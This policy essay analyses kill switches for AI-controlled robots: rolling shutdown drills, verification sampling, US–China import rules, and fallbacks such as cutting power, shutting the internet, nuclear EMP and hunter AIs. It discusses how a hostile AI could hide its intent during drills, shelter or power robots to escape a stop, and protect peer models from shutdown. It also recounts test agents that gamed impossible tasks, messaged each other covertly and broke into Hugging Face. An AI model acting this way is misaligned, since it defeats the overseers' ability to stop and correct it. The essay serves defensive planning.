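Robots are easier to check than chips because anyone can see whether a robot has stopped, while it is difficult to tell from outside what a chip is computing. Customers, neighbours and repair technicians also see robots doing useful work, and could report one without a registration code. This would help most with robots in shops and streets, and least with those in a private warehouse.

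### Shutdown drills

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a post by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that do not comply. ControlAI compares these shutdowns to the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which operators test with a message every hour.

A drill that stopped every robot at once would be more disruptive than pausing a chatbot. Robots would have to put down what they were carrying and sit, and if the design required restarting them in person, somebody would have to go to each one. At five minutes per robot, restarting 100,000 would take more than 8,300 hours of work. Hospitals would want an exemption, but then nobody would know whether their robots could be stopped.

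Rolling drills would avoid most of this. If keyholders stopped a different random 1/26 of the robots each week, every robot would go through one drill in six months. Each drill would involve about 3,850 robots, more than the 2,995 needed to detect a fault rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence. Hospitals could take part when their robots were idle. A worldwide drill every few years would still be useful to test whether the keyholders and the network could handle all the robots at once.

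Inspectors must also confirm that the robots stopped, because a signed acknowledgement does not prove that they did. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) describes the same limit in the security features of ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. These features protect messages from tampering in transit but do not establish that the data match the robot's physical state. Measuring the motor current would give better evidence, and having a person watch the robot would be better still.

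Inspectors can use the same sampling method after a real emergency. Suppose 95,000 of 100,000 robots acknowledge the order and 5,000 are silent. Inspectors could visit 299 of the silent robots, chosen at random. If all 299 were motionless, the inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 50 of the 5,000 (1%) were still moving. But they would have to count any robot they could not find as running.

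A successful drill shows that the equipment works and that the robots obey when nothing is at stake, but not that they would obey under hostile control. An AI planning a takeover could hide its intentions in a drill just as it could in a laboratory test. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI would resist in a real emergency. If it would obey in drills either way, the chance is still 1% after a hundred perfect drills.

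Hiding whether an order is a drill would help only a little. Keyholders could send the same signed order in drills and emergencies, so the message wouldn't reveal which it was. But an AI about to attempt a takeover would know that an order it received then was not a drill.

A better test would assume that the AI is hostile. Inspectors could give a team of hackers full control of a robot's main computer, tell them to keep the robot moving by any means, and then send the stop order. The hackers could also jam the radio, fake the acknowledgement or try to reprogram the safety chip. If the separate safety circuit still cut the torque, the stop would not depend on the AI's cooperation. If the circuit failed, the designers would learn what to fix. The test would depend on the hackers' skill, though, and a future AI might find an attack that they missed.

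## Why states may refuse, and which robots would escape

A government that believed every inspection report could still refuse the switch, because keyholders abroad who can stop robots everywhere could also stop the ones in its hospitals, factories and army. The United States has already restricted robot imports over a similar fear, that foreigners could take control of the machines.

### The American import restriction

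On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, put foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" on its Covered List of equipment that threatens national security. Equipment on the list cannot get the FCC authorisation that almost every electronic device needs before being imported or sold in the United States. The FCC cannot add to the list on its own initiative. It acted on a formal determination from a group of security agencies convened by the White House.

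The definition in Mondaq (2026) covers only robots that can move on the ground, can work at a distance from their human operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock. The robot must also have a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software for functions such as navigation or remote control. That software can run on the robot or elsewhere, and it includes the weights of an AI model (the numbers learned in training).

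The definition excludes connected road vehicles of any weight, trains, aircraft, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. It includes robot vacuums and lawnmowers (National Law Review, 2026). A shutdown agreement that used this definition would therefore stop robot vacuums but not drones or robotaxis. The United States has other import rules for some of the excluded machines. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the FCC listed foreign drones in December 2025, and a Commerce Department rule restricts connected cars with links to China or Russia.

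A robot counts as foreign-produced if it was made abroad, regardless of who owns the company. A robot assembled in the United States also counts as foreign-produced unless American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029.

The FCC (2026) quoted the agencies' warning that hostile actors could use data from the robots to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots". The agencies cited the published flaws in Unitree's robots and household vacuums as evidence. They came even closer to describing a kill switch in their determination on power inverters, which the FCC listed on the same day, where they warned that foreign firms could turn the inverters off. *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears* (Constantin, 2026) summarized the worry about both products as a hostile power spying through them or switching them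 off remotely.

Adam Chan, the FCC chairman's national security counsel, defended the decision in ChinaTalk's *FCC’s Adam Chan on the New Robot Rule* (2026). He asked whether a business would rather pay a little more for its robots or always face the "risk of a potential total shutoff". He was talking about dependence on foreign suppliers. Suppliers take months to cripple a business by withholding new machines, but a foreign holder of the kill-switch keys could do it in seconds.

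### Robots already in the country

The restriction applies only to new models. In a fact sheet, the FCC (2026) said that people can keep using robots they own and that shops can go on importing and selling models it authorised earlier. Manufacturers can also keep sending those robots software updates until at least 1 January 2029.

So Chinese companies keep the connection through which someone could take over the robots. The FCC had good reason to allow this, because robots without updates would keep their known security flaws. But the restriction therefore does little to limit foreign control of robots already in American homes and warehouses.

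Changes to the hardware of these older models need a separate waiver. The FCC granted the first one for a robot in early November, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). If Congress wanted stop receivers in foreign robots already on the market, the FCC would have to grant many more waivers or change its rules.

Foreign manufacturers can apply to the Department of War for an exemption if they plan to move production to the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists exemptions up to late October for Swedish, Indian, South Korean and American companies, but none for a Chinese one. Applicants must disclose any foreign government influence and name whoever is responsible for software updates, but they do not have to state who can stop the robot. Washington could easily use the application to demand a stop key that only Americans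 hold.

### China's reply and its share of the market

On 30 July China's commerce ministry told the United States to revoke the listing or face countermeasures. The ministry called robots normal traded goods and accused Washington of targeting Chinese companies while pretending to be neutral, according to Global Times' *China will take resolute countermeasures if US insists on robot, inverter bans* (2026). Chan answered that the rule names no country and that Unitree is free to open an American factory. Both descriptions are accurate, because the text is neutral but a rule against foreign humanoids mostly affects Chinese ones.

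IDC put China's share of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 at 77.9%, according to TechNode. Smart Analytics Global put it at more than 97%, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). In Smart Analytics Global's count, AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about 14,300 of the world's 19,100 humanoids, or three-quarters. KSL's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* reports that the American companies Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most in all of 2025.

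If each manufacturer's home government controlled the switch in its robots, China could stop most of the world's humanoids and the United States almost none. Two governments would have a claim on some robots. In June, Nvidia presented a humanoid design that puts its own technology in a Unitree body. The United States might be able to order the AI in such a robot shut down, while China controlled the switch on the motors.

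This position could also cost China sales. Global Times reported that the large British retailers Tesco, Asda and Next already use warehouse robots from the Chinese company Geek+. These retailers would have a strong reason to buy elsewhere if they learned that Beijing could halt their warehouses. China therefore has a commercial interest in a switch that its customers' governments control, though it would lose leverage over those governments.

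### Robots outside a civilian agreement

If governments settled these differences and required a switch in every new civilian robot, the robots sold before then would not have one. Smart Analytics Global expects manufacturers to ship around 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030. If shipments grow at a steady rate in between and nobody scraps a robot, a rule that started in 2028 would leave about 15% of the humanoids sold from 2025 to 2030 without a switch, and a rule that started in 2030 would leave about 56% without one.

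Hobbyists and criminals could also build their own robots. The American restriction does not cover motors or batteries sold separately, according to Sidley, although the restriction on drones does cover critical parts. A shutdown agreement could cover critical parts too, but motors are used in so many other machines that customs officers would struggle to tell which ones were for robots.

The American definition excludes robots with no network connection. That makes sense if the fear is hijacking over the internet, but it is backwards for a shutdown, because a stop order cannot reach these robots.

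Sellers may also lie about what they are selling. Chan described a drone company whose application apparently named an American manufacturer that had never heard of the company. He said the FCC was also looking at companies that may be selling restricted drones under other brand names. People who wanted robots without switches could use the same tricks, and those machines would never appear on the register that inspectors check.

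Research exemptions could let more robots escape a shutdown than intended. According to National Law Review, the FCC allows companies to import up to 4,000 restricted robots for research and development, and has proposed cutting this to 40. In a world with 100,000 robots, a single exemption of 4,000 would leave 4% of them outside a shutdown.

A robot whose owner has bypassed the safety circuit would stay on the register and count towards coverage, but it would keep moving in an emergency.

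Openly released AI models make it harder to stop robots by shutting off their models at the data centre. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy, and the developer cannot take it back. The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June would have achieved little if people had already had copies. But an open model does not help a robot escape a switch that cuts the motor torque. The main gap is a home-built robot running a downloaded model, because no manufacturer or AI company could carry out an order to stop it.

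Military robots would be the most dangerous to exempt from a shutdown agreement, because they would be the most useful to a hostile AI. Existing rules already make similar exceptions. The FCC's restriction does not affect purchases by the federal government, and the European Union's machinery rules exclude machines built specially for the military. Armed forces have good reason to want an exemption from a shutdown agreement too, since an enemy with stolen keys could stop their robots during a battle.

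### Geneva, the Pentagon and Manchester

The main international talks on military robots concern lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. On 21 November 2026, after five days in Geneva, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on these weapons, but left open whether it will be legally binding. A majority wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, and the final text uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that 163 states had used a UN committee meeting a month earlier to call for negotiations.

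The expert group preparing the talks has discussed something close to a shutdown requirement. Its December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), would have states ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner", or that they destroy or deactivate themselves, or both. A weapon with a self-destruct timer could therefore comply without any remote stop. The clause also leaves deactivation to the country that uses the weapon, so it would not give anyone else the means to shut the weapon down.

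Some governments may not accept even that as law. The chair told a UN (2026) meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to a UN transcript, Turkey put on record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, and that the work should not lead to a binding instrument.

The talks also cover only some of the machines a hostile AI could use. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a remotely operated drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person makes every targeting decision. A robot that carries ammunition is not one either. An AI that took over the operator's controls could still use both.

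The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target for it to begin operating. The command could make a national shutdown capability easier to run, because a single organisation would know which drones exist and who controls them, but creating the command does not require such a capability.

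The UK's proposal is broader and vaguer. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, to agree a Manchester Compact on AI. The G20 summit is on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles. One is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit.

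Stepping in could mean shutting an AI down, but none of the four principles requires that or mentions robots. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these could be more specific. The institute has told Burnham there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If so, the standards should include a way to stop an AI without its cooperation.

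### Joining or keeping exempt robots

A country that imports most of its robots has the most to gain from a switch if its own government holds the keys. China would expose a much larger domestic industry to a foreign stop order than the United States would. The United States would like to be able to stop Chinese robots, but it has just restricted imports to prevent China from being able to stop robots in the United States. All of these countries would be safer if no robot could escape a shutdown, but each would be safer still if its own robots were the only ones that could escape.

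A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why states may refuse. Two countries each choose whether to put a switch in every robot or keep some military robots exempt. Protection from a hostile AI is worth 10 points to each country if both cover every robot, 4 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. A country loses 3 points if foreigners can stop all its robots. If only one country keeps exempt robots, it gains a military advantage worth 5 points and the other loses 5. The table gives one country's total.

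| Type of switch | Both cover every robot | Only this country does | Only the other country does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One global switch | 7 | −4 | 9 | 0 |
| National switches | 10 | −1 | 9 | 0 |

With a global switch, each country does better by keeping robots that are exempt from it, whatever the other does. Each then scores 0, although both would have preferred 7.

National switches, which foreigners cannot use, remove the loss of 3 points. Each country then does best to cover every robot if the other does the same, but not if the other cheats. With these numbers, a country should join only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be complying. Whether an agreement is possible could therefore depend on inspections.

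This result is easily reversed. If some governments might hesitate to use their national switches, joint protection could be worth 8 points rather than 10, and keeping exempt robots would again be the better choice.

### National switches with a shared alarm

Under this arrangement, a robot would obey only the keyholders of the country where it works. A government that found signs of a hostile AI would alert the others, and each would decide whether to stop its own robots. The Manchester Compact could help even without requiring a switch, because it would ask developers to report incidents quickly. The arrangement would also resolve much of the American objection, as long as the foreign manufacturer has no other way to access the robot.

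When each government must shut down its own robots, the slowest one delays the full shutdown. If a country with 40% of the world's robots spent a day checking the alarm, at most 60% would stop that day. A hostile AI could focus on that country, or move robots there beforehand.

Governments could agree that robots stop automatically 30 minutes after an alarm unless national keyholders object. Cutting off those keyholders would then no longer keep the robots running. But a foreign government could raise a false alarm and cut off the keyholders to stop another country's robots, which was the original fear. Requiring alarms from several rival countries would make that harder but would also slow the stop.

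### Mutual keys and limits on robots

The United States and China could instead each hold a key to the other's robots. If one key were enough to stop them, only the threat of retaliation would prevent abuse, and that threat is weak against a country with far fewer robots than its rival. At the earlier cost of $500 per robot, a country with 1,000 robots could do $25 million of damage by stopping a rival's 50,000, and would lose only $500,000 if the rival retaliated. It could also stop the rival's robots just before a war and keep its own exempt military robots running.

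If every order needed both countries' keys, neither could use the kill switch to attack the other, but either could block a justified shutdown. Mutual keys would be most useful between allies, who worry less about sabotage but still want a second opinion before a disruptive shutdown.

Limits on the total number of robots would reduce the scale of any failure. But they would require China to restrain an industry that forecasters expect to grow about eightfold by 2030, and nothing in China's response to the American restriction suggests that it would do so. The limits would also be hard to verify, because existing counts of humanoids differ widely.

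States would more easily accept a limit on exempt robots alone, but if 20 countries could each keep 1,000 of them, a hostile AI would have 20,000 robots to target.

Limits on what exempt robots can do look more promising. Countries could agree not to exempt any robot that can build or repair others, since a hostile AI would need such machines to replace its losses. They could also limit how long each military robot may operate, and how far it may travel, without renewed approval. The December draft from Geneva already includes limits on duration and area.

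An army could hold its own renewal keys. Its robots would still stop if nobody renewed their permissions, but no foreigner could stop them in battle. This is probably the most that armed forces would accept. It would work against an AI that had taken over the robots, but not against one that had also taken over the army's renewal system.

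## Cutting power, networks and electronics instead

Some robots would keep running despite a stop order or an expired permission, because their makers left out the switch or somebody bypassed it. People could still try to cut off these robots' computing or electricity, or disable their electronics. The mildest methods affect little besides the robots, but each works on only some of them. The most drastic would cripple whole countries and might still leave some robots running.

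### Shutting the data centres

If a hostile AI runs only in data centres, shutting it down is technically fairly simple, according to Barnett and colleagues. Staff can turn off the servers, or a government can order the electricity company to cut the supply. Large data centres usually have backup generators, so someone would have to turn those off too.

Robots with AI on board would keep working, though. A hostile AI that expected to lose its data centres could copy a smaller model onto the robots beforehand. The smaller model might not need much computing power, since the mobile robot Pixel can run its AI on a laptop.

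People would also have to find the right data centres. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing the AI through its IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Tracing might be enough if the AI had spread to only a few sites. But if it had copied itself onto thousands of personal computers, they think finding every copy could be effectively impossible. They propose making it harder for an AI to spread, for example by having cloud companies and online financial services check that their customers are real people.

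Shutting down every data centre that might hold a copy would do far more damage. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that ordinary models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. The same buildings may also handle payments, hospital records and the keyholders' messages.

### Running down the batteries

A robot with AI on board still needs electricity. Full-size humanoids typically have a battery life of two to four hours, according to the Chinese manufacturer UBTECH, which was responding to criticism of its new U1 humanoid's short battery life (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*, 2026).

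The table below gives figures for three other models, taken from Boston Dynamics' specification sheet for the Atlas humanoid, *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2025); Edwards's *UBTech unveils ‘world’s first’ humanoid robot to autonomously swap its own battery* (2025); and Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*.

| Robot | Running time per charge | How it gets more power |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting | Swaps its own battery in 3 minutes |
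| Walker S2 | 4 hours standing, or 2 walking | Swaps its own battery in under 3 minutes |
| Figure 03 | 5 hours | Recharges at up to 2 kilowatts |

These are manufacturers' figures, and hard use can shorten battery life considerably. At a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, the winning humanoid finished in 2 hours 40 minutes. TBPN Digest's *China's humanoid robots complete half marathon in Beijing* (2025) reports that robots needed three battery changes during the race, despite ratings of two hours per charge. If the winner changed its battery three times, its four batteries lasted an average of about 40 minutes each.

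Suppose 100,000 robots run for four hours per charge, and their batteries are at random levels when people cut off all charging. If the robots keep working, half will stop within two hours and the rest within four. Cutting off charging is much faster than waiting for 24-hour permissions to expire, and it works even on robots whose owners have bypassed the stop receiver. But a hostile AI could switch some robots off to save their batteries, then use them days later.

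Robots that swap their own batteries are harder to stop by cutting the power. The Walker S2 carries two packs, so one can power the robot while it replaces the other. UBTECH says the robot's software decides whether to swap or recharge, so a hostile AI that controlled the software could make that choice. An Atlas battery takes an hour and a half to charge and lasts four hours in normal use, so two batteries and one charger can keep the robot working around the clock. To stop it, people would have to take away the charged spares as well as cut the power, because with five spares it could run for 24 hours without an electricity supply.

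Cutting the mains would not necessarily stop the charging either. Atlas charges from an ordinary 110-volt supply, which Boston Dynamics advertises as a way to avoid rewiring a factory. A robot with a charger could therefore also use the sockets in many other buildings, or a portable generator.

Robots do not need much power. The battery in Figure's robot holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours and lasts five hours, so the robot uses about 460 watts on average. A two-kilowatt generator could keep four such robots running continuously. An electric car with a full 60-kilowatt-hour battery could recharge one robot about 26 times, enough for 130 hours of work, if no energy were lost in charging.

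Manufacturers are trying to make interruptions even shorter, because customers want robots that can work several shifts. Agility Robotics wants its next Digit to work more than 20 hours a day by charging rapidly (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*). A coming Samsung humanoid will reportedly change both its own batteries in ten minutes (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung's humanoid robot could self-swap its dual batteries*). Battery swapping is also reaching customers outside China. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, names the aircraft maker Airbus and the chipmaker Texas Instruments as buyers of the Walker S2.

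A second switch could instead go in the battery. Figure's battery pack already contains switches and fuses that prevent faults such as overheating and overcharging. A similar circuit could block the current unless an authorised charger had renewed the pack's permission in the past six hours. If the keyholders stopped renewals, every pack would go dead within six hours, and a hostile AI would have to modify each one to prevent this. The robot would need a warning before the current stopped so that it could sit down. The scheme would not cover homemade batteries.

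### Disabling robots one at a time

People could also go to each robot and disable it, which is reasonable for a few machines but very slow for a large fleet. Suppose a team of four needs two hours to find, corner and disable a robot. If a stop order had halted 99% of 100,000 robots, 200 teams could deal with the remaining 1,000 in ten hours. If the order had failed completely, the same teams would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks without a break.

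An active humanoid would be dangerous to approach. Atlas weighs 90 kg, stands 1.9 metres tall and can briefly lift 50 kg. Water would probably not stop it, because its casing is rated IP67 and can survive brief immersion. Nobody could quickly pull out the battery of Figure's robot, because it is built into the torso, inside a steel and aluminium case that can survive a one-metre drop onto concrete.

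It would usually be safer to lock the robot in a room without chargers or spare batteries and wait. After four or five hours, a team could enter and remove the battery or disconnect the motors. A robot that had switched itself off to save power would look the same as one with a flat battery, so the team would still need to be careful.

Damaged robots might also return to work. A factory's maintenance staff can replace any limb on an Atlas in under five minutes. If another robot learned to do this, a broken arm would disable an Atlas only briefly. The teams would therefore have to collect spare limbs and remove disabled robots from the building.

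### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

All of these measures require people to know where the robots or servers are. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the American think tank RAND, considered what options might remain if a hostile AI had spread around the world and catastrophe was imminent. He chose three that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and AI that attacks other AI. He told Vox that people suggest such "wild options" without working out whether they are possible.

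A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground creates an electromagnetic pulse, which sends sudden high voltages through wires below. The first and fastest part of the pulse, called E1, threatens electronics most. Its electric field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength, even a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components connected to it. Above a certain size, a larger warhead does not make the field much stronger.

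The strongest pulse reaches a fairly small area. The warhead generally has to explode less than 100 km up to produce the peak field on the ground. The pulse may then cover more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, directly under the explosion, get more than three-quarters of the peak.

Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, and by the same arithmetic, covering all of it would take about 1,500. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one. Robots that survived the first pulse could use the gaps to get indoors.

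Being indoors would help them a lot. A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 decibels of shielding, which reduces the field to a tenth. The one-centimetre antenna would then pick up about 50 volts instead of 500. Brick and concrete also weaken the field, but by less. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would reduce the damage by an amount that is hard to predict. Vermeer thinks nobody can know the overall effect without setting off a real pulse.

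The most serious problem with using the pulse against robots is that it could do more harm to people than to the machines. Long wires pick up more energy than short ones, and a power grid's wires are far longer than a humanoid robot's. A later, slower part of the pulse could also cause catastrophic damage to the grid. Vermeer warns that shielded robots might be largely unaffected, while people would lose the computers, communications and electricity they needed to fight back. A robot with a metal shell, working in a metal warehouse, might have much of this shielding even if nobody planned it.

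Losing the grid would eventually leave many robots without power, but hospitals, water pumps and refrigerators would lose power too. A hostile AI that had prepared for a blackout could also have stored batteries and generators. Vermeer suggests that an electromagnetic pulse might be a last resort, especially when a hostile AI has a strong physical presence. That seems doubtful if its robots are shielded, because they would be the machines most likely to survive.

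The pulse could also start a nuclear war. To cover other countries, the United States would have to explode warheads above them, which would look to their governments like a nuclear first strike. Even if the warheads harmed nobody directly, they would damage power and communications. Vermeer argues that without advance communication and a credible explanation, nuclear-armed adversaries, and perhaps allies, could retaliate. But a public explanation beforehand would give the AI time to shelter its robots.

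He concludes that the conditions for a useful pulse are extremely unlikely to all hold, particularly if it has to work worldwide. If officials know which data centres or regions matter, cutting their power would do less damage than a pulse and would not look like a nuclear attack.

### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop a hostile AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer considers disrupting traffic routing, domain name lookup, and the physical connections between networks.

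Each network on the internet uses the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses it can reach, and its neighbours use the announcements to route data. A small group of backbone companies (Tier 1 providers) can reach the whole internet through agreements with one another. If they all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable.

But the United States would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably foreign. No published list of them exists. Automatic monitoring might also detect the withdrawals and reverse or filter them. Even if the shutdown worked, a capable AI could try to build new routes through smaller networks and private connections.

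BGPSec, a more secure version of the protocol, uses cryptographic certificates to check announcements. Revoking a network's certificates could make it invisible to other networks that use BGPSec. This would be easier than taking over every backbone company, but few networks use BGPSec. In a 2022 survey of participants in a routing-security scheme, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version, though the sample was not representative.

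The Domain Name System, which turns a website's name into its numerical address, is easier for the United States to reach. Its top level consists of 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

Shutting down the root servers would take effect slowly, because many other servers keep copies of their information. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. People would then find it very hard to use the internet, but an AI could store the numerical addresses it needed and connect without looking up names. The shutdown might therefore hinder the people fighting the AI more than the AI.

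Disconnecting cables would be harder to get around, but there are too many to disconnect them all. The internet has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Traffic is concentrated, though, and one estimate is that 50 to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through a group of data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of submarine cables could disrupt a large majority of traffic.

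That would slow the AI's copies but not fully separate them, because satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still work. A thorough disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of almost every government. None of the three approaches would remove the AI from machines it already controlled, and people would have to find those machines without the internet.

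Robots with on-board AI would keep working without an internet connection, and those in the same warehouse could still coordinate over local Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

Cutting the internet would, however, eventually stop robots with working kill switches, including those in hospitals, if they renewed their permissions online. The keyholders would also need to send any stop order and count the replies before anyone cut the connection, unless the robots had separate radio receivers.

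### AI that hunts other AI

Vermeer's last option is to release software that attacks the hostile AI on the computers it has occupied. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and take up computing power, leaving less for the AI. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would find the hostile AI's copies and delete them.

The vermin would have to break into computers, adapt to each one and survive the AI's attempts to remove it. Ideally it would have its own kill switch so that people could clear it away afterwards, but the hostile AI might discover that switch and use it first. Vermeer treats the switch as optional because stopping the AI could matter more than cleaning up, so people might have to accept a lasting infection of the world's computers.

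The hunter would be more precise but could also be more dangerous. It might need as much freedom to act as the opponent it has to beat, and people might then be unable to control it. Tight restrictions could keep it safe but make it too weak to win. It might also refuse to fight, since some current models protected other models from shutdown in the peer-preservation experiments.

People could give the hunter entire data centres, while the hostile AI might have to scavenge computing power from many hijacked devices. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions on the hunter. He considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative.

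A hunter used against robots would also need a way to break into them. It could reach an online robot through the manufacturer's update service or an unfixed security flaw, then disable the motor software. But a hostile AI that had taken over the robot could fix the flaw or disconnect it from the internet. The hunter might still enter over Bluetooth, as UniBLEed did on the G1, but only from another device within range. Its developers would have to stockpile ways to hijack robots, which criminals or a hostile AI could steal.

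### Microwave weapons

High-powered microwave weapons direct radio energy at electronics to disrupt or damage them, without a nuclear explosion. Vermeer left them out because, after a brief initial examination, he thought they would be hard to scale up worldwide. He excluded physical attacks on power stations and computing sites for the same reason, and listed all of these as possible subjects for future research.

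His reason does not rule out using microwaves locally. A weapon that disabled the robots in one warehouse might be useful even if it could not reach the next town, and it would not affect the national power grid. But it would have to be within range when the robots started moving, and it might also damage medical equipment or the robots' emergency-stop circuits. A metal shell that protected a robot from a nuclear pulse could also weaken the microwaves, so the police would need to test the weapon on the models they expected to face.

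## Whether a shutdown would defeat a hostile takeover

A kill switch that passes every inspection could still fail against an AI that knows about it and has had years to prepare. A shutdown can stop a hostile takeover only if people notice the attempt, agree on its cause and issue the order, and the robots then receive the order and obey it.

### Five steps and one opponent

If each step works 90% of the time and the steps are independent, all five work 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. Raising one step to 99% brings the total to only 65%, while removing a step brings it to 66%. Expiring permissions remove a step because the robot does not have to receive anything in order to stop.

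An AI that can hide from a monitoring system can probably also break into a keyholder's phone or a robot's stop receiver, so these safeguards should not be assumed to fail independently in a takeover. Independence is a reasonable assumption about accidents, because a sleepy operator does not make a radio receiver more likely to break.

Suppose a clumsy AI makes four in five takeover attempts and a capable AI makes the rest. Each step works 98% of the time against the clumsy AI but only 58% of the time against the capable one. The average for each step is still 90%, so measuring the steps separately would give the same results as before. The whole sequence works about 90% of the time against the clumsy AI and 7% against the capable one. The overall success rate is 74%, higher than the earlier 59%, but nearly all of the successes are against the clumsy AI.

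A capable AI could also concentrate on disrupting one step. If it cut that step's chance of working from 90% to 20%, the whole sequence would work 13% of the time. Raising another step's chance to 99% would then increase that only to 14%.

### The robots left running

The probability that a shutdown succeeds does not measure how many robots escape it. Suppose one design for a fleet of 100,000 has a 59% chance of stopping every robot, another has a 90% chance of stopping 95,000, and either stops none if it fails. On average, the first leaves 41,000 robots running and the second leaves 14,500. The second is better if the AI needs 20,000 robots to succeed, but useless if it needs only 1,000, because at least 5,000 always keep running.

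Nobody knows how many robots a takeover would need. A few dozen might be enough to seize the building where keyholders meet, but running power stations, mines and chip factories without people would take far more.

The remaining robots might also build others. If 5,000 robots controlled the right factories and could double their number every six months, they would be back to 100,000 in a little over two years. At the rate assumed earlier, 200 teams could disable 5,000 robots by hand in about 50 hours, if they could find them. A partial shutdown can therefore be very valuable, but only if people use the time to find and disable the remaining robots.

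### How long it took to notice

The best evidence on the first step comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking puzzles, and roughly a third of the puzzles were accidentally impossible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to find out how to fool the test's scoring system.

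The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What happened | Days since first row |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff decide the test can continue | 0 |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service and switch it off; tests resume two days later | 8 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 14 |
| 19 July | Another alert reveals suspicious activity inside OpenAI | 22 |
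| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the break-in and stops the tests | 23 |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model | 32 |

The security tool correctly raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The failure was in the decision that followed, so better sensors alone would not have fixed it. Noticing a takeover attempt also requires recognising that a strange alert matters.

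The last row shows how hard it can be to find every system that needs to be shut down. On 23 July OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down everything that used this family of models, but six days later they found another version. OpenAI was searching its own computers, and a government looking for robots in thousands of private warehouses would have a harder job.

Hugging Face reacted faster, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted system with picking out the intrusion from routine activity. The company then used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. It ran an open model on its own computers because commercial models, whose safety filters could not distinguish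 a defender from an attacker, had refused to help. Luck may also have helped, since 80,000 Hours reports that most of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July and that nobody knows why.

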